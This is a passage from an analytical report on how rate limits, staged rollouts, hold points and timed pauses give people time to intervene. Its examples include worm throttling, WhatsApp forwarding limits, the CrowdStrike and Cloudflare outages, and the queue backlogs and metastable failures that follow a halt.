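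Balthrop and colleagues consider the main attraction of throttling to be that it works whatever the shape of the network. The alternative is to fully protect only the best-connected machines or users. That would mean protecting about 10 per cent of one network of email address books, and about 87 per cent of a network of people who had recently exchanged emails. A virus writer can also switch from one network to another. Throttling works on any of these networks, but only if nearly everyone has it. With partial coverage, the shape of the network matters again.

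### Limiting traffic in both directions

Jamil and Chen model the spread of a computer worm with a model of human disease in which people catch an illness more easily from their own household than from strangers. In place of households, they use ten parts of a network of 120,000 machines. Each part connects to the rest through a router, and some routers limit suspicious traffic. The worm has the same contact rate as Slammer, which spread across the internet in minutes in 2003.

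They also model limiters on individual machines. In the early stage of that model, growth slows by exactly the factor in the coverage formula. Jamil and Chen say that the outbreak slows "exponentially" as coverage rises, whereas earlier researchers they cite called the slowdown linear. Both can be right, because the growth rate falls linearly as coverage rises, and the number of infected machines at a given early moment depends exponentially on that rate.

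A router that limits only outgoing traffic protects other parts of the network. Its own machines can still catch the worm from parts without limits and pass it to one another, both at full speed, because traffic between them doesn't go through the router. If the router also limits incoming traffic, very little of the worm's traffic can enter or leave its part of the network. A worm that gets inside still chooses addresses at random, and the router slows the nine in ten attempts that go to other parts of the network, so the local outbreak grows at about a tenth of the usual speed.

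Jamil and Chen find that limiting traffic in both directions works much better than limiting only outgoing traffic, as measured by the total number of machines infected, and that the advantage grows with coverage. But when the limits are very strict, the outbreak among unprotected machines follows the same equation whether or not the protected parts also limit incoming traffic, so the extra limit gives the unprotected machines no more time. It mainly helps the organisations that install it. That may be a good thing, because a company has more reason to pay for its own protection than for a limit that benefits others.

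Incoming worm traffic is harder to recognise because it arrives from many sources at once. Jamil and Chen therefore switch on the incoming limit only after a delay, equal to the time an unhindered worm would take to infect a quarter of all machines. If recognising a fast worm took longer than that, few machines would be left to protect.

### How fast containment has to be

Moore and colleagues simulate the spread of Code-Red among 360,000 vulnerable machines to find how soon a defence must start in order to keep infections below 1 per cent after 24 hours. They require the defence to succeed in 95 per cent of runs because chance has a large effect early in an outbreak. After four hours, Code-Red had infected 55 per cent of the machines on average but 80 per cent in an unlucky run.

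They compare two ways of blocking the worm. In the first, every machine ignores traffic from addresses known to be infected. Each infected machine has to be identified separately, so the defence must react within 20 minutes. In the second, filters block traffic that contains the worm's code. Identifying the worm once is enough to block it from every infected machine, so the defence can take up to two hours to react. If the worm spreads ten times as fast, filtering must start within 18 minutes, even if the defenders accept 10 per cent of machines being infected, and if it spreads a hundred times as fast, filtering must start within two minutes.

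Moore and colleagues conclude from the 2001 Code-Red outbreak that system administrators can't routinely intervene in less than 24 hours. It took 16 days for the weakness that the worm exploited to be fixed on most machines. The 24-hour figure is a judgement based on one outbreak and doesn't show much about how response times vary, but it is better evidence than a guess.

Code-Red leaves defenders two hours to respond, but they need 24. On these figures, a throttle that slowed the worm tenfold on every machine would give them 20 hours, which is almost enough. If only three quarters of the machines had the throttle, they would get about six hours. A throttle that allowed a new contact only every two seconds would slow the worm twentyfold, giving defenders the full 24 hours if at least 97 per cent of machines had it.

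If every machine has the throttle, the speed at which the worm tries to spread hardly matters, because each machine can make only one new contact a second. The worm that would have left people two minutes to intervene leaves them about 33 hours. If only 75 per cent of machines have the throttle, the rest still spread the worm at full speed, and people have only eight minutes.

Moore and colleagues also simulated partial coverage, with filters at the 100 largest internet providers, which carry 98.9 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines. In the unlucky runs, a worm that tried 100 addresses a second still infected at least 18 per cent of machines within 24 hours, however quickly the filters reacted. The coverage formula gives a similar but slightly more optimistic result. If only 1.1 per cent of contacts get through, the worm slows about 91-fold and needs 27 hours, instead of 18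 minutes, to infect 10 per cent of machines. The difference may arise because the open paths are bunched together.

The location of the filters also matters. Putting them in half of all customer networks, more than 5,000 in total, gave a much worse result than putting them in the 100 providers.

### Worms that stay below the limit

So far the worm has always tried new addresses as fast as possible. A worm writer who knows about the throttle can limit the worm to one new address a second, so the queue never fills and the throttle never cuts the machine off.

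Suppose a worm can try ten addresses a second, and a fraction f of machines have a throttle that cuts off any machine trying that many. If the worm runs at full speed, only the unprotected machines spread it, and it grows at 1 − f times its original rate. If it slows to one address a second, every machine spreads it, but at a tenth of the original rate. The attacker does better at full speed when coverage is below 90 per cent, and by slowing down when coverage is above that. With 99 per cent coverage, the fast worm takes 100 times as long to spread as it would without throttles, and the slow one takes only ten times as long. A simulation that includes only fast worms would then overstate the spreading time by a factor of ten.

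The quiet worm is also harder to notice because it doesn't fill the queue, and a full queue is an excellent alarm. People may therefore detect the worm late and have less of the extra time that the limiter gives them to intervene.

Targeting vulnerable machines accurately helps an attacker even more than slowing the worm down. Code-Red wasted nearly all its attempts, because only about one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. Moore and colleagues mention the idea of a "flash worm", which carries a list of all the vulnerable machines and divides it among its copies. If every attempt succeeded, one new contact a second from each infected machine would double the number of infections every second, and the worm would reach 360,000 machines in about 19 seconds. In practice, the worm would also need time to copy itself. Even so, the throttle's benefit depends on the worm having to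 search for vulnerable machines.

A worm could also hide in a machine's normal communication by attacking only the machines in the working set. It would meet no delay, but it would have few targets at a time. Jamil and Chen point out that a worm could also switch off a throttle installed on the machine it has taken over. This weakness is an argument for putting the limiter in the router.

Balthrop and colleagues suggest that rate limits could help wherever an attack or a chain of failures spreads faster than people can respond. AI trading agents may be an example. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, slower agents did less damage, but the researchers did not measure any human response.

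### Limits on forwarding messages

Rumours spread from person to person much as worms spread between machines, and the people who respond are moderators and fact-checkers. WhatsApp once let users forward a message to 256 people or groups at a time. It later lowered the limit to 20 and then to five.

de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tested these three limits in simulated networks. They built the networks from public political groups that they had joined around elections in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The largest, in India, had 5,839 groups and about 363,000 users, and the smallest, in Indonesia, had 217 groups and about 8,400 users.

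The simulation starts with one user who shares a rumour. Everyone in a group that receives it counts as exposed. Each exposed user may then share it with other groups, up to the limit, and counts as infected after sharing it. The probability of sharing represents how catchy the rumour is.

The number of exposed users grew very quickly under all three limits, and a message could spread through a whole network within about 60 simulation steps. A group can have up to 256 members, so five forwards may reach more than a thousand people. Many users also belong to only a few groups, so they never reach the limit, much like a worm that makes one contact a second.

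It is hard to tell how much time the limit gains. De Freitas Melo and colleagues variously say that limits slow the spread slightly, that they slow it tenfold, and, in their conclusion, that a limit of five delays it by up to two orders of magnitude compared with 256. The larger figures are for the time until the last user has shared the rumour. A moderator would want to act long before then, so a delay near the end of an outbreak is of little use to her.

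They do identify a window for intervention. If a rumour survived for 100 steps, more than half of users saw it, and if it survived for 150, nearly everyone shared it. At around 50 steps, many people had seen it but few had passed it on, so the platform could still switch off forwarding for that message. But they report this test only for a limit of five. The window might be nearly as long with a limit of 20, in which case the lower limit would add little time to intervene.

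The simulation's steps don't correspond to minutes, so the team also ran a version with realistic waiting times, taken from the images they had tracked. When the Indian rumour followed the bursts of posting in the data, it reached 60 per cent of users within 200 minutes. In Brazil, a rumour took about two days to reach half of users, and in Indonesia it took more than two weeks to reach 80 per cent. The team found more automated, spam-like posting in India. A fact-checker who needs a day would be too late in India but in time in Brazil and Indonesia. All these runs used a limit of five, so they show how much time is available with the slowdown, not how much time it adds.

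WhatsApp's actual limit may be weaker than the simulated one. In the model, a user can send the rumour to no more than five groups in total. WhatsApp limited only how many groups could receive it at once, so a determined user could forward it again, much as a seller could get round CME's cap on single orders.

### Slowing a topic while someone checks it

*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to simulating a moderator's delay. The researchers fitted a model to 454 bursts of false or misleading claims on Twitter around the 2020 US election, totalling 10.5 million posts. In the model, a claim spreads faster when accounts with more followers post about it, and it loses appeal over time. The researchers then reran the bursts with various measures in place and counted the posts.

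A platform can use a "virality circuit breaker" to slow the spread of a topic without deleting anything, for example by no longer recommending it. Despite its name, it works as a rate limiter because it slows the spread without stopping it. In the simulation, it starts after a fixed time, regardless of the number of posts.

| Measure | Starts after | Reduction in posts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove everything on the topic | 30 minutes | 93.8% |
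| Remove everything on the topic | 4 hours | 55.6% |
| Reduce virality by 10 per cent | 4 hours | 45.3% |
| Persuade users to share 10 per cent less | at once | 26.4% |

In the third result, reducing virality by 10 per cent after four hours achieves most of what complete removal would, and much more than a 10 per cent cut in sharing from the beginning. This effect looks almost too large, and the two percentages probably measure different things. Virality is a setting in the model, and the number of posts seems to depend on it very steeply, so a platform might have to cut sharing by far more than 10 per cent to get the same effect.

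The first two rows show that removal prevents fewer posts when the decision takes longer. If moderators took 30 minutes for half of the bursts and four hours for the other half, removal would prevent about 75 per cent of posts. But the researchers chose these delays rather than timing moderators. They also warn that the figures assume a platform can detect and check a claim in the time allowed. If moderators acted on one burst in five, and those bursts were typical, removal after 30 minutes would prevent only about 19 per cent of all posts.

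Bak-Coleman and colleagues also simulated a slowdown followed by a decision, in which the platform slows 5 per cent of content after two hours and removes a fifth of that content after four hours. Combined with reminders to users and bans on repeat offenders, this reduced posts by 53.3 per cent. Most of the reduction must come from the reminders and bans, unless the 5 per cent included an unusually large share of the biggest bursts.

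A researcher could measure how much time the slowdown gives moderators by comparing how late they can remove the topic, with and without it, and still prevent the same share of posts. Without the slowdown, removal after four hours prevents 55.6 per cent of posts. If the platform slows the topic after 30 minutes and removal after seven hours then prevents the same share, the slowdown has given moderators three more hours. If the slowdown prevents that share without any removal, it has succeeded by making the moderators' decision unnecessary for this goal rather than by giving them more time.

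The deadline for intervening also depends on whether the harm is sharing a claim or believing it. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* (Tokita, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) combined surveys with Twitter records for 139 popular news articles, 37 of them false or misleading. The users most likely to believe a false article tended to see it earlier than those likely to doubt it. In simulations, common platform measures only modestly reduced how many likely believers saw an article, and the effects shrank quickly unless the platform acted within a few hours.

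For their study, Tokita and colleagues sent each article to six professional fact-checkers within 48 hours of publication. A platform's own staff might well work faster. But if checking takes even one day, a slowdown that begins after the verdict comes too late for most of the people it should protect. To protect them, it would have to begin before anyone knows whether the article is false.

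## Hold points and staged rollout

A hold point has to stop every case at the same stage, including those that look healthy, because the slowdown begins before anyone knows whether something is wrong.

Engineers use hold points when they commission a nuclear reactor. They load the fuel, start a weak chain reaction and then raise the power in steps, testing the plant at each one. At certain steps, even if every reading is normal, they must stop until the regulator or a senior manager has reviewed the results and agreed to let them continue.

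A hold point doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can't fail to start the way the exchange's pause did after the false report in Wang and Saxena's simulated market. Its drawback is that nearly all of the waiting is unnecessary. If one software update in 200 is faulty, 199 out of 200 holds are false triggers.

### Timed holds and approvals

A timed hold ends automatically after a set period. Apple's App Store, for example, lets developers release an update over seven days on a fixed schedule (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023, *Balancing Risk and Reward*). If nobody checks the early results, a faulty update still reaches every user at the end of the schedule.

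An approval hold lasts until a person releases it. The danger is that the person approves a faulty change, perhaps out of habit.

Software can also release the hold once its measurements have been normal for long enough. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system built at the ride-hailing company Uber. A new feature can reach all users only if no alarm has sounded and enough people have used it that a fault of a given size would probably have set one off. The second condition is needed because a fault could easily go undetected among the first ten users.

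### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small file specifying which suspicious behaviour the software should look for. The file required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Computers that loaded the file crashed when the software tried to read past the end of the input list.

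According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. That was reasonably fast, given that people had to notice the problem, find its cause and replace the file. But because nothing delayed the file's distribution, it could reach any Windows computer that was online during those 78 minutes with a recent version of the software. Withdrawing the file protected computers that connected later but didn't repair those that kept crashing, some of which people had to fix by hand. By 29 July, the number of computers online had returned to about 99 per cent of its earlier level.

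CrowdStrike already released new versions of the software itself in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everybody, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The small files, which the company classed as configuration data, skipped these stages so that the company could respond quickly to new threats.

The company also trusted its record because four earlier files of the same kind had caused no trouble. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), those files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. The July file was the first to require a particular value, so the earlier successes hadn't tested whether the software could read that input.

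### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

Cloudflare carries internet traffic for other companies' websites. One of its systems distinguishes human visitors from automated ones, using a file that Cloudflare regenerates every five minutes and sends to its whole network. On 18 November 2025, a database change made this file too large for the software to load. Cloudflare (2025) gives the following timeline.

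| Time (UTC) | Event | Minutes since first errors |
|---|---|---|
| 11:05 | Staff change the database | – |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic starts to fail | 0 |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem | 3 |
| 11:32 | Staff start to investigate | 4 |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident of the cause | 129 |
| 14:24 | Staff stop the file from spreading | 176 |
| 14:30 | Most traffic flows normally | 182 |

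Cloudflare took three minutes to notice the problem and two hours to find its cause. Staff suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also went down by coincidence, which strengthened the suspicion.

The strange pattern came from a staged rollout. Staff were updating the database one part at a time, so whether each new file was good or bad depended on which part had produced it. But every file went to the entire network within seconds, so the gradual update gave customers very little protection. It also made the fault harder to diagnose and, in the terms used for the worm, may have increased the time required more than the time available. A staged rollout has to hold back the effects of a change as well as the change itself.

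Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, which affected 28 per cent of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes. Staff had rushed out a change to protect customers from a newly found weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites, so delaying the change would also have been risky.

### What the companies changed

CrowdStrike now sends each file first to a small group of machines, known as a canary group, and then to progressively wider groups. After each step, the company collects data for a while before taking the next, and it withdraws the file if problems appear. Customers can also decide when and where to accept these files. A hospital can wait until other customers have accepted a file, though this only works if some customers accept it early.

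Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan to release configuration changes in stages. New software already went to employees' traffic first and then to growing shares of customers, but configuration changes reached 90 per cent of servers within seconds. Under the plan, each team decides what counts as failure and how long to wait. Some teams choose longer waits, and others tolerate fewer errors and accept more false triggers. If a stage fails, software undoes the change without human approval.

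Cloudflare (2026) reported in May that most configuration changes now go out this way. The company expects that a repeat of the November change would affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. The company's prediction is plausible, since an automated test detected the November errors within three minutes.

Rolling out one change at a time can also shorten the time people need to intervene, because an engineer who knows which change just went out can undo it first and look for the cause later. In November, staff spent most of the outage looking for the cause. This advantage shrinks when changes overlap. One Cloudflare system received more than 50 deployments in a single week, about one every three and a half hours, and they often ran in parallel.

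Cloudflare also helped its staff respond faster. During both outages, its own security systems had kept them from the tools they needed. The company has since set up backup access for 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 people.

Long stages make no sense for some processes. If Cloudflare took three hours to roll out a file that it regenerates every five minutes, 36 versions would be rolling out at once, and a person approving each version would have to review 288 a day. Cloudflare therefore added a simpler protection, in which a machine that can't read a new file keeps using the old one.

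### A rollout in four stages

Suppose a company has 10,000 machines and sends each update to 1 per cent of them, then to 10, 50 and 100 per cent, at one-hour intervals. People need some time R to detect a faulty update and stop the rollout. As with the worm, R is lognormal with a σ of 0.8, but the median is now 40 minutes.

The first 100 machines always get the faulty update. The next 900 get it only if R is longer than an hour, the next 4,000 only if it is longer than two, and the last 5,000 only if it is longer than three. The average number of machines exposed is therefore

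100 + 900 × 31% + 4,000 × 8.5% + 5,000 × 3.0% ≈ 870

Without stages, the figure would be 10,000. But with stages, a sound update takes three hours longer to reach everyone, and the average machine waits 2.4 hours for it.

Outcomes vary widely around the average. People stop the fault at 100 machines in 69 per cent of cases, but in 3 per cent it reaches all 10,000. If people took 78 minutes to stop it, as at CrowdStrike, the update would reach 1,000 machines. If they took 176 minutes, as at Cloudflare, it would reach 5,000, and they would stop it four minutes before the last stage was due to begin.

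Longer stages reduce the average exposure, but each extra hour reduces it by less. The average is about 2,700 machines with half-hour stages and about 240 with two-hour stages.

An approval hold might work better or worse than hourly stages that need no approval. Suppose an engineer has to approve the update after the first stage, and it then goes to every machine at once. If she always recognises a fault, a faulty update reaches only 100 machines. If she approves 8 per cent of faulty updates, a faulty update reaches about 890 machines on average, which is no better than the hourly stages.

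### When a small stage hides the fault

Middle stages are useful because some faults don't show up in small groups of machines. The calculation ignored this and assumed that people notice a fault as quickly on 100 machines as on 10,000. Under that assumption, the company would do better to keep the update on 1 per cent of machines for the whole three hours and then send it to everyone, which would cut the average exposure from 870 to about 400.

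At the other extreme, the speed at which people find a fault could be proportional to the number of machines that have it. An hour at 1 per cent would then reveal no more than 36 seconds at full scale would. Between these extremes, the speed could be proportional to the square root of that number, so that a fault takes ten times as long to find at 1 per cent as at full scale. The table applies each assumption to the whole of R and gives the average number of machines exposed.

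| Rollout plan | Equally fast at any size | Ten times slower at 1% | A hundred times slower at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour each at 1%, 10% and 50% | 870 | 5,200 | 7,700 |
| Three hours at 1% | 400 | 8,400 | 10,000 |
| 100 hours at 1%, 10 at 10%, 2 at 50% | 100 | 100 | 870 |

If faults are a hundred times harder to find at 1 per cent, more than half of faulty updates reach all 10,000 machines despite the hourly stages. To get back to 870, the company would have to stretch the rollout from three hours to nearly five days. These figures are somewhat too pessimistic, because the number of machines affects how long it takes to notice a fault but has little effect on how long the decision takes afterwards.

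Which column applies depends on the fault. The CrowdStrike file crashed the computers that loaded it, so 100 crashed machines would have been nearly as clear a sign as 10,000. But engineers would have had to compare the updated machines with the others to see it. CrowdStrike notes that the number of computers connected to its service typically varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so even if an entire 1 per cent stage crashed, the total would fall by no more than that.

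Rare faults are much easier to miss. If a fault affects one machine in 1,000, a stage of 100 machines has only a 10 per cent chance of including an affected machine. With 1,000 machines the chance is 63 per cent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 per cent.

It also matters which machines receive a change first. For one of its systems, Cloudflare releases changes to non-paying customers first, which protects its most important customers. But if the non-paying customers seldom use a feature, releasing to them first tests it poorly. Zhao and colleagues warn of the same problem when a company tries a feature in a couple of cities before releasing it everywhere.

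### Simulations of stage size and length

Zhao and colleagues simulated a slower and a faster rollout of an app feature. In the slower schedule, the feature went to 1, 5, 20 and 50 per cent of users, and in the faster one the second stage was 10 per cent instead of 5. Each stage lasted a day, and software checked every hour for a fault that changed one measure of how people used the app by about 5 per cent. The researchers ran each version 200 times.

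The software found the fault after an average of 63 hours on the slower schedule and 55 hours on the faster one. It needed roughly 12,000 observations in both cases. So for subtle faults like this one, the number of users matters more than the number of hours, and the right-hand columns of the table are more accurate.

The average harm was also nearly the same, but the faster schedule raised the share of runs in which harm exceeded a set limit from 5 to 9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with real data from Uber, the share rose from 12 to 22 per cent, which is less likely to be due to chance.

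The software in these runs also withdrew the feature, so the simulation did not need a person. If a developer responded to the alarm instead and took 40 minutes, the total time would rise by about 1 per cent. Faults this subtle require long stages because the data come in slowly, and this gives people plenty of time to decide.

Checking every hour for a week means running a test 168 times, and an ordinary statistical test repeated that often will raise false alarms far more often than its stated rate. The Uber system uses a sequential test, which allows for repeated checks, and it raised false alarms in at most 4 per cent of rollouts of sound features. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes a similar method at Netflix. One of its stated benefits is that developers no longer have to watch a release themselves.

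Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella (2022), in *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning*, varied the length of the stages. They replayed a record of 136 faults, which testers had found in about 25 hours, through three stages with 50 testers, 1,000 users and 10,000 users. The software moved to the next stage after a set period without failure, and any failure sent it back to the testers. They tried about 100 values for each of the two failure-free periods, in every combination.

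Pritchard and colleagues assume in their model that faults appear in proportion to the number of users, so 1,000 users find them 20 times as fast as 50 testers. They admit that strict proportion is too simple, because testers deliberately try to break things. Longer waits reduced the time users spent without a working system but delayed the finished product, and the researchers doubt that any one schedule would suit every company. Every repair in the model takes ten units of time, so the results don't show how a slow or confused response would change the best schedule.

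Li and colleagues' method sets the size of each stage during the rollout rather than in advance. The company chooses a budget for total harm and a small acceptable probability of exceeding it. After each stage, the method estimates how much of the budget is left and calculates the largest next group that keeps the risk acceptable. If the company accepts a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the budget across four stages, it can allow about 1.3 per cent at each. When the budget runs out, the next group has no users and the rollout stops.

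The method assumes that a fault harms only the users who have the new feature. But in Cloudflare's outage, a fault in the system for spotting automated visitors also stopped customers from logging in to manage their websites.

### Widening a system's authority in steps

Staged automation applies the same idea to a system's permissions. Suppose a shop lets software approve refunds of up to £50 and plans to raise the limit if nothing goes wrong. The shop needs to decide how many trouble-free refunds are enough to justify raising it.

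After n cases without a failure, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below

1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

which is close to 3/n when n is large. If the shop will accept an average loss of 5p per refund, it can afford one wrong £50 refund in 1,000. It needs about 3,000 trouble-free refunds to be confident of that, or a month's worth at 100 a day. With a limit of £500, the same average loss allows only one wrong refund in 10,000. The shop would need about 30,000 trouble-free refunds before raising the limit, which would take ten months.

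By this formula, CrowdStrike's four successful files were consistent with a failure rate as high as 53 per cent. Even 4,000 such files would have provided no evidence about the 21st input. Small refunds are similarly weak evidence about large ones, partly because large ones attract more determined fraudsters. The shop could get better evidence by having the software judge large refunds while staff still make the decisions, and comparing its judgments with theirs.

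Old successes can also become less useful as evidence. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) studies AI models whose surroundings change after training, so that a new version may already have learned from misleading data. It treats how long to compare the old and new versions, and the margin that triggers a return to the old one, as settings to test by experiment. The shop could likewise count only its most recent 3,000 refunds. It should also wait long enough to learn of mistakes, since a customer may take weeks to complain.

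The shop then has to decide what triggers a step back. Under the simplest rule, which lowers the limit after a single wrong refund, a good system that fails once in 10,000 cases would still have a 26 per cent chance of a step back within 3,000 refunds. If the shop waited for a second failure, the chance would fall to 4 per cent. However, a system that had got worse, and now failed once in 500 cases, would then keep its authority for about 1,000 refunds instead of 500. That means one more wrong refund, which the shop can easily afford. Where a failure could kill someone, the limit should be lowered after the first one.

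A budget like that of Li and colleagues would account for severity, since one large loss could use up as much of it as many small ones. When a rollout takes a step back, someone also has to take over the work. Shop staff can handle a refund the next morning, but a driver who suddenly has to steer cannot wait. OpenAI took a cautious step forward in 2026, when it returned a long-running AI model to internal use under restrictions.

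### Time-limited pauses for city systems

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes rules for taking control away from the software that runs traffic lights, heating and power supplies. An engineer on duty could pause the software for up to four hours if there was immediate danger. A city official could pause it for up to 72 hours if it was treating some residents unfairly or serving them badly. A board that includes residents could pause it for up to 30 days over serious and lasting problems.

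Each pause could give a slower but more accountable group time to take over the decision. The engineer can act without full evidence, and the official has four hours to gather more. But a pause that starts at ten on a Friday night would end at two in the morning, when the official is probably asleep.

Waiting is fairly safe under this proposal because the city switches to a simpler system it has already tested. Traffic lights, for example, would follow fixed timings with a pedestrian phase in every cycle. In a simulated grid of 16 junctions, the switch cut the median wait for pedestrians from 90 seconds to 56 and added six seconds to the average delay for vehicles.

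Mushkani compared the software with and without an override but didn't vary the length of the pause, so the limits of four hours, 72 hours and 30 days are a matter of judgement. If the simpler system delays drivers by only six seconds, the city could leave it running until someone makes a decision, even if that takes all weekend.

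## What the slowdown costs, including the restart

Mushkani's city could wait because fixed traffic-light timings took over while the software was paused. Few organisations have such a good fallback, and their work often stays delayed after the pause ends. A simulation should therefore record how long normal work is delayed, how many activations are false triggers, how much activity moves to places without the slowdown, and what goes wrong at the restart.

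### When a pause pays for itself

A pause is worth having if the losses it prevents in a year exceed the cost of all its activations in that year:

I × L × Δp > N × c

Here, I is the number of real incidents a year, L is the loss from an incident that nobody stops in time, and Δp is the increase in the chance of a timely intervention. N is the number of activations a year, including false triggers, and c is the cost of each activation.

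Suppose the company with the worm expects two real incidents a year, each costing $5 million if nobody stops it. A 15-minute pause raises the chance of a timely intervention from 19 to 81 per cent (61.4 percentage points before rounding), which prevents about $6.14 million in losses a year. If each activation costs $40,000, the company breaks even at about 153 activations a year. Two of those would be real incidents, so it could afford about 151 false triggers, or one every two or three days.

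This tolerance depends heavily on how often real incidents happen. If there were one every ten years, the benefits of the pause would outweigh its harms only up to about eight activations a year. A mistake about response times matters less. If the operator's median response took 15 minutes instead of 10, the limit would fall from 153 activations to 139.

A pause can pass this test even if its trigger is far too sensitive. Suppose the company lowers the threshold and activations rise from 20 a year to 150, but the pause catches no additional incidents. The pause still saves more than it costs overall, but the 130 extra activations waste $5.2 million a year. Each activation costs $40,000 and saves about $3.07 million on average if the incident is real, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a real incident is above 1.3 per cent. The company should check separately whether the extra activations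 exceed that figure.

### The queue after a halt

The $40,000 has to cover more than the 15 minutes of the pause, because work keeps arriving while nobody is processing it. If work arrives at rate a and the halt lasts for time h, a backlog of ah builds up. After the restart, the system can process work at rate s, but new work still arrives at rate a, so the backlog shrinks at only s − a. The time needed to clear it is

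ah / (s − a)

Suppose a server can process 100 requests a minute and receives 80. A 15-minute halt leaves 1,200 requests waiting. The server has room for only 20 extra requests a minute, so it needs another hour to catch up.

| Normal load, as a share of capacity | Time to clear a 15-minute halt | Total delay, compared with the delay during the halt alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 minutes | 2 times |
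| 80% | 1 hour | 5 times |
| 90% | 2 hours 15 minutes | 10 times |
| 95% | 4 hours 45 minutes | 20 times |

The last column is the total waiting time of all requests. If the $40,000 is entirely the cost of this waiting at 80 per cent load, only $8,000 of it is incurred during the halt. A manager who counted only that part would think the company could afford 767 activations a year instead of 153.

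Doubling the length of a halt quadruples the total delay, because twice as many requests wait twice as long on average. A 30-minute pause would therefore cost $160,000, and it would raise the chance of a timely intervention to 94 per cent. It would pay for itself only if it were activated no more than 47 times a year, and it would be better than the 15-minute pause only if it were activated fewer than about 11 times a year.

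A rate limiter causes no backlog if its cap is above the normal arrival rate of work. The formula also doesn't apply to an exchange that reopens with a call auction, since the auction can match thousands of waiting orders at once. Some work never comes back, as when a customer gives up and shops elsewhere, which shortens the queue but loses the company a sale.

### When retries keep a system overloaded

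The backlog formula assumes that each request joins the queue once, but most programs resend a request if they get no answer within a set time, called the timeout. These retries help when a message gets lost, but after a halt they can add work faster than the server can clear it. The server then stays overloaded even after the halt ends and the number of users returns to normal. Engineers call this a metastable failure.

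*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a general framework for such failures, drawing on years of experience with large systems. A system is stable if it can recover from any temporary overload, and vulnerable if it works normally but an overload could cause a lasting failure. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control systems, health care and operations research already knew about this kind of problem.

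*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend any unanswered request every four steps. The server recovers from a small surge in demand, but after a larger one the number of unanswered requests grows without limit, even once demand has returned to 30. This happens partly because the server spends its time on retries of requests it has already answered.

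A deliberate halt could have the same effect as the surge. If more than 140 requests are waiting, a new one waits more than four steps, so the client sends it again. The 30 new requests per step then become at least 60, but the server can process only 35. A five-step halt leaves 150 requests waiting, before counting any retries. The server would clear them in 30 steps according to the backlog formula, but with retries it would probably never catch up.

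The maximum length of a queue can determine whether a system recovers from overload. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can process ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients time out after five seconds and retry up to five times. Demand rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returns to five. If the queue can hold 150 requests, the server stays overloaded for the remaining 30 minutes of the simulation. If it can hold only 35, the server recovers. This is probably because a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, by which time the clients have timed out, whereas a queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds.

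With the longer queue, Isaacs and colleagues put the tipping point at about 40 queued requests and at least 30 waiting to be retried. By simple arithmetic, an 11-second pause would leave 55 requests in the queue, 30 of them timed out. So a pause too short for most human decisions might disable a server that normally runs at half its capacity.

In one experiment in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues stopped a real program from processing requests for a while as new ones kept arriving, which is very close to a deliberate halt. Even short stalls led to lasting failure at high request rates, while at low rates the program mostly recovered unless the stall was very long. The waiting requests filled the computer's memory, and the program slowed down because it had to spend more time freeing memory, so the failure didn't involve retries.

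In another experiment, they cut the processing power of a database's main server by 80 per cent for ten seconds. The database didn't recover in a run of more than eight minutes. Clients were sending about 20,000 requests a second, three times the normal number, and only about 600 succeeded. The database did recover when the cut lasted nine seconds, when it was 78 per cent, and when there were 30 per cent fewer requests to begin with. The team describes only one run of each version, so chance may partly explain why such small changes made a difference.

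Huang and colleagues also prove a rule for avoiding the problem. A system always recovers if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which the failure can multiply the work. If clients may retry twice, each request can become three, so a load below one third of capacity is safe. At 80 per cent load, the factor would have to stay below 1.25, which leaves almost no room for retries. The rule is cautious, since a system above the limit may still recover, and few companies want to leave two thirds of their servers idle to follow it.

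Other protections require fewer resources. Farahbakhsh and colleagues say that the failure in their model disappears if clients wait longer before each successive retry. They prefer to have the server process original requests before retries, which avoids the extra waiting. An operator who plans a pause can also program the clients in advance to stop retrying until the restart.

Even a small chance of a failed restart can change the break-even calculation. If one activation in 100 led to an outage costing $2 million, the average cost per activation would rise from $40,000 to $60,000, and the company could afford 102 activations a year instead of 153. A simulation needs to include retries and memory limits to estimate this cost, and the result still needs checking. When Isaacs and colleagues ran the same scenario on a test service, the share of retries after the surge was 20 per cent higher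 than in their simulation. They consider simulated results of little practical value until engineers confirm them on the real system.

### How AWS restarted in October 2025

Metastable failures are common in major outages. Huang and colleagues found 21 likely cases in public incident reports. Retries kept more than half of these failures going, and engineers had to reduce the load to end more than half. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers over the internet, had to do the same in October 2025.

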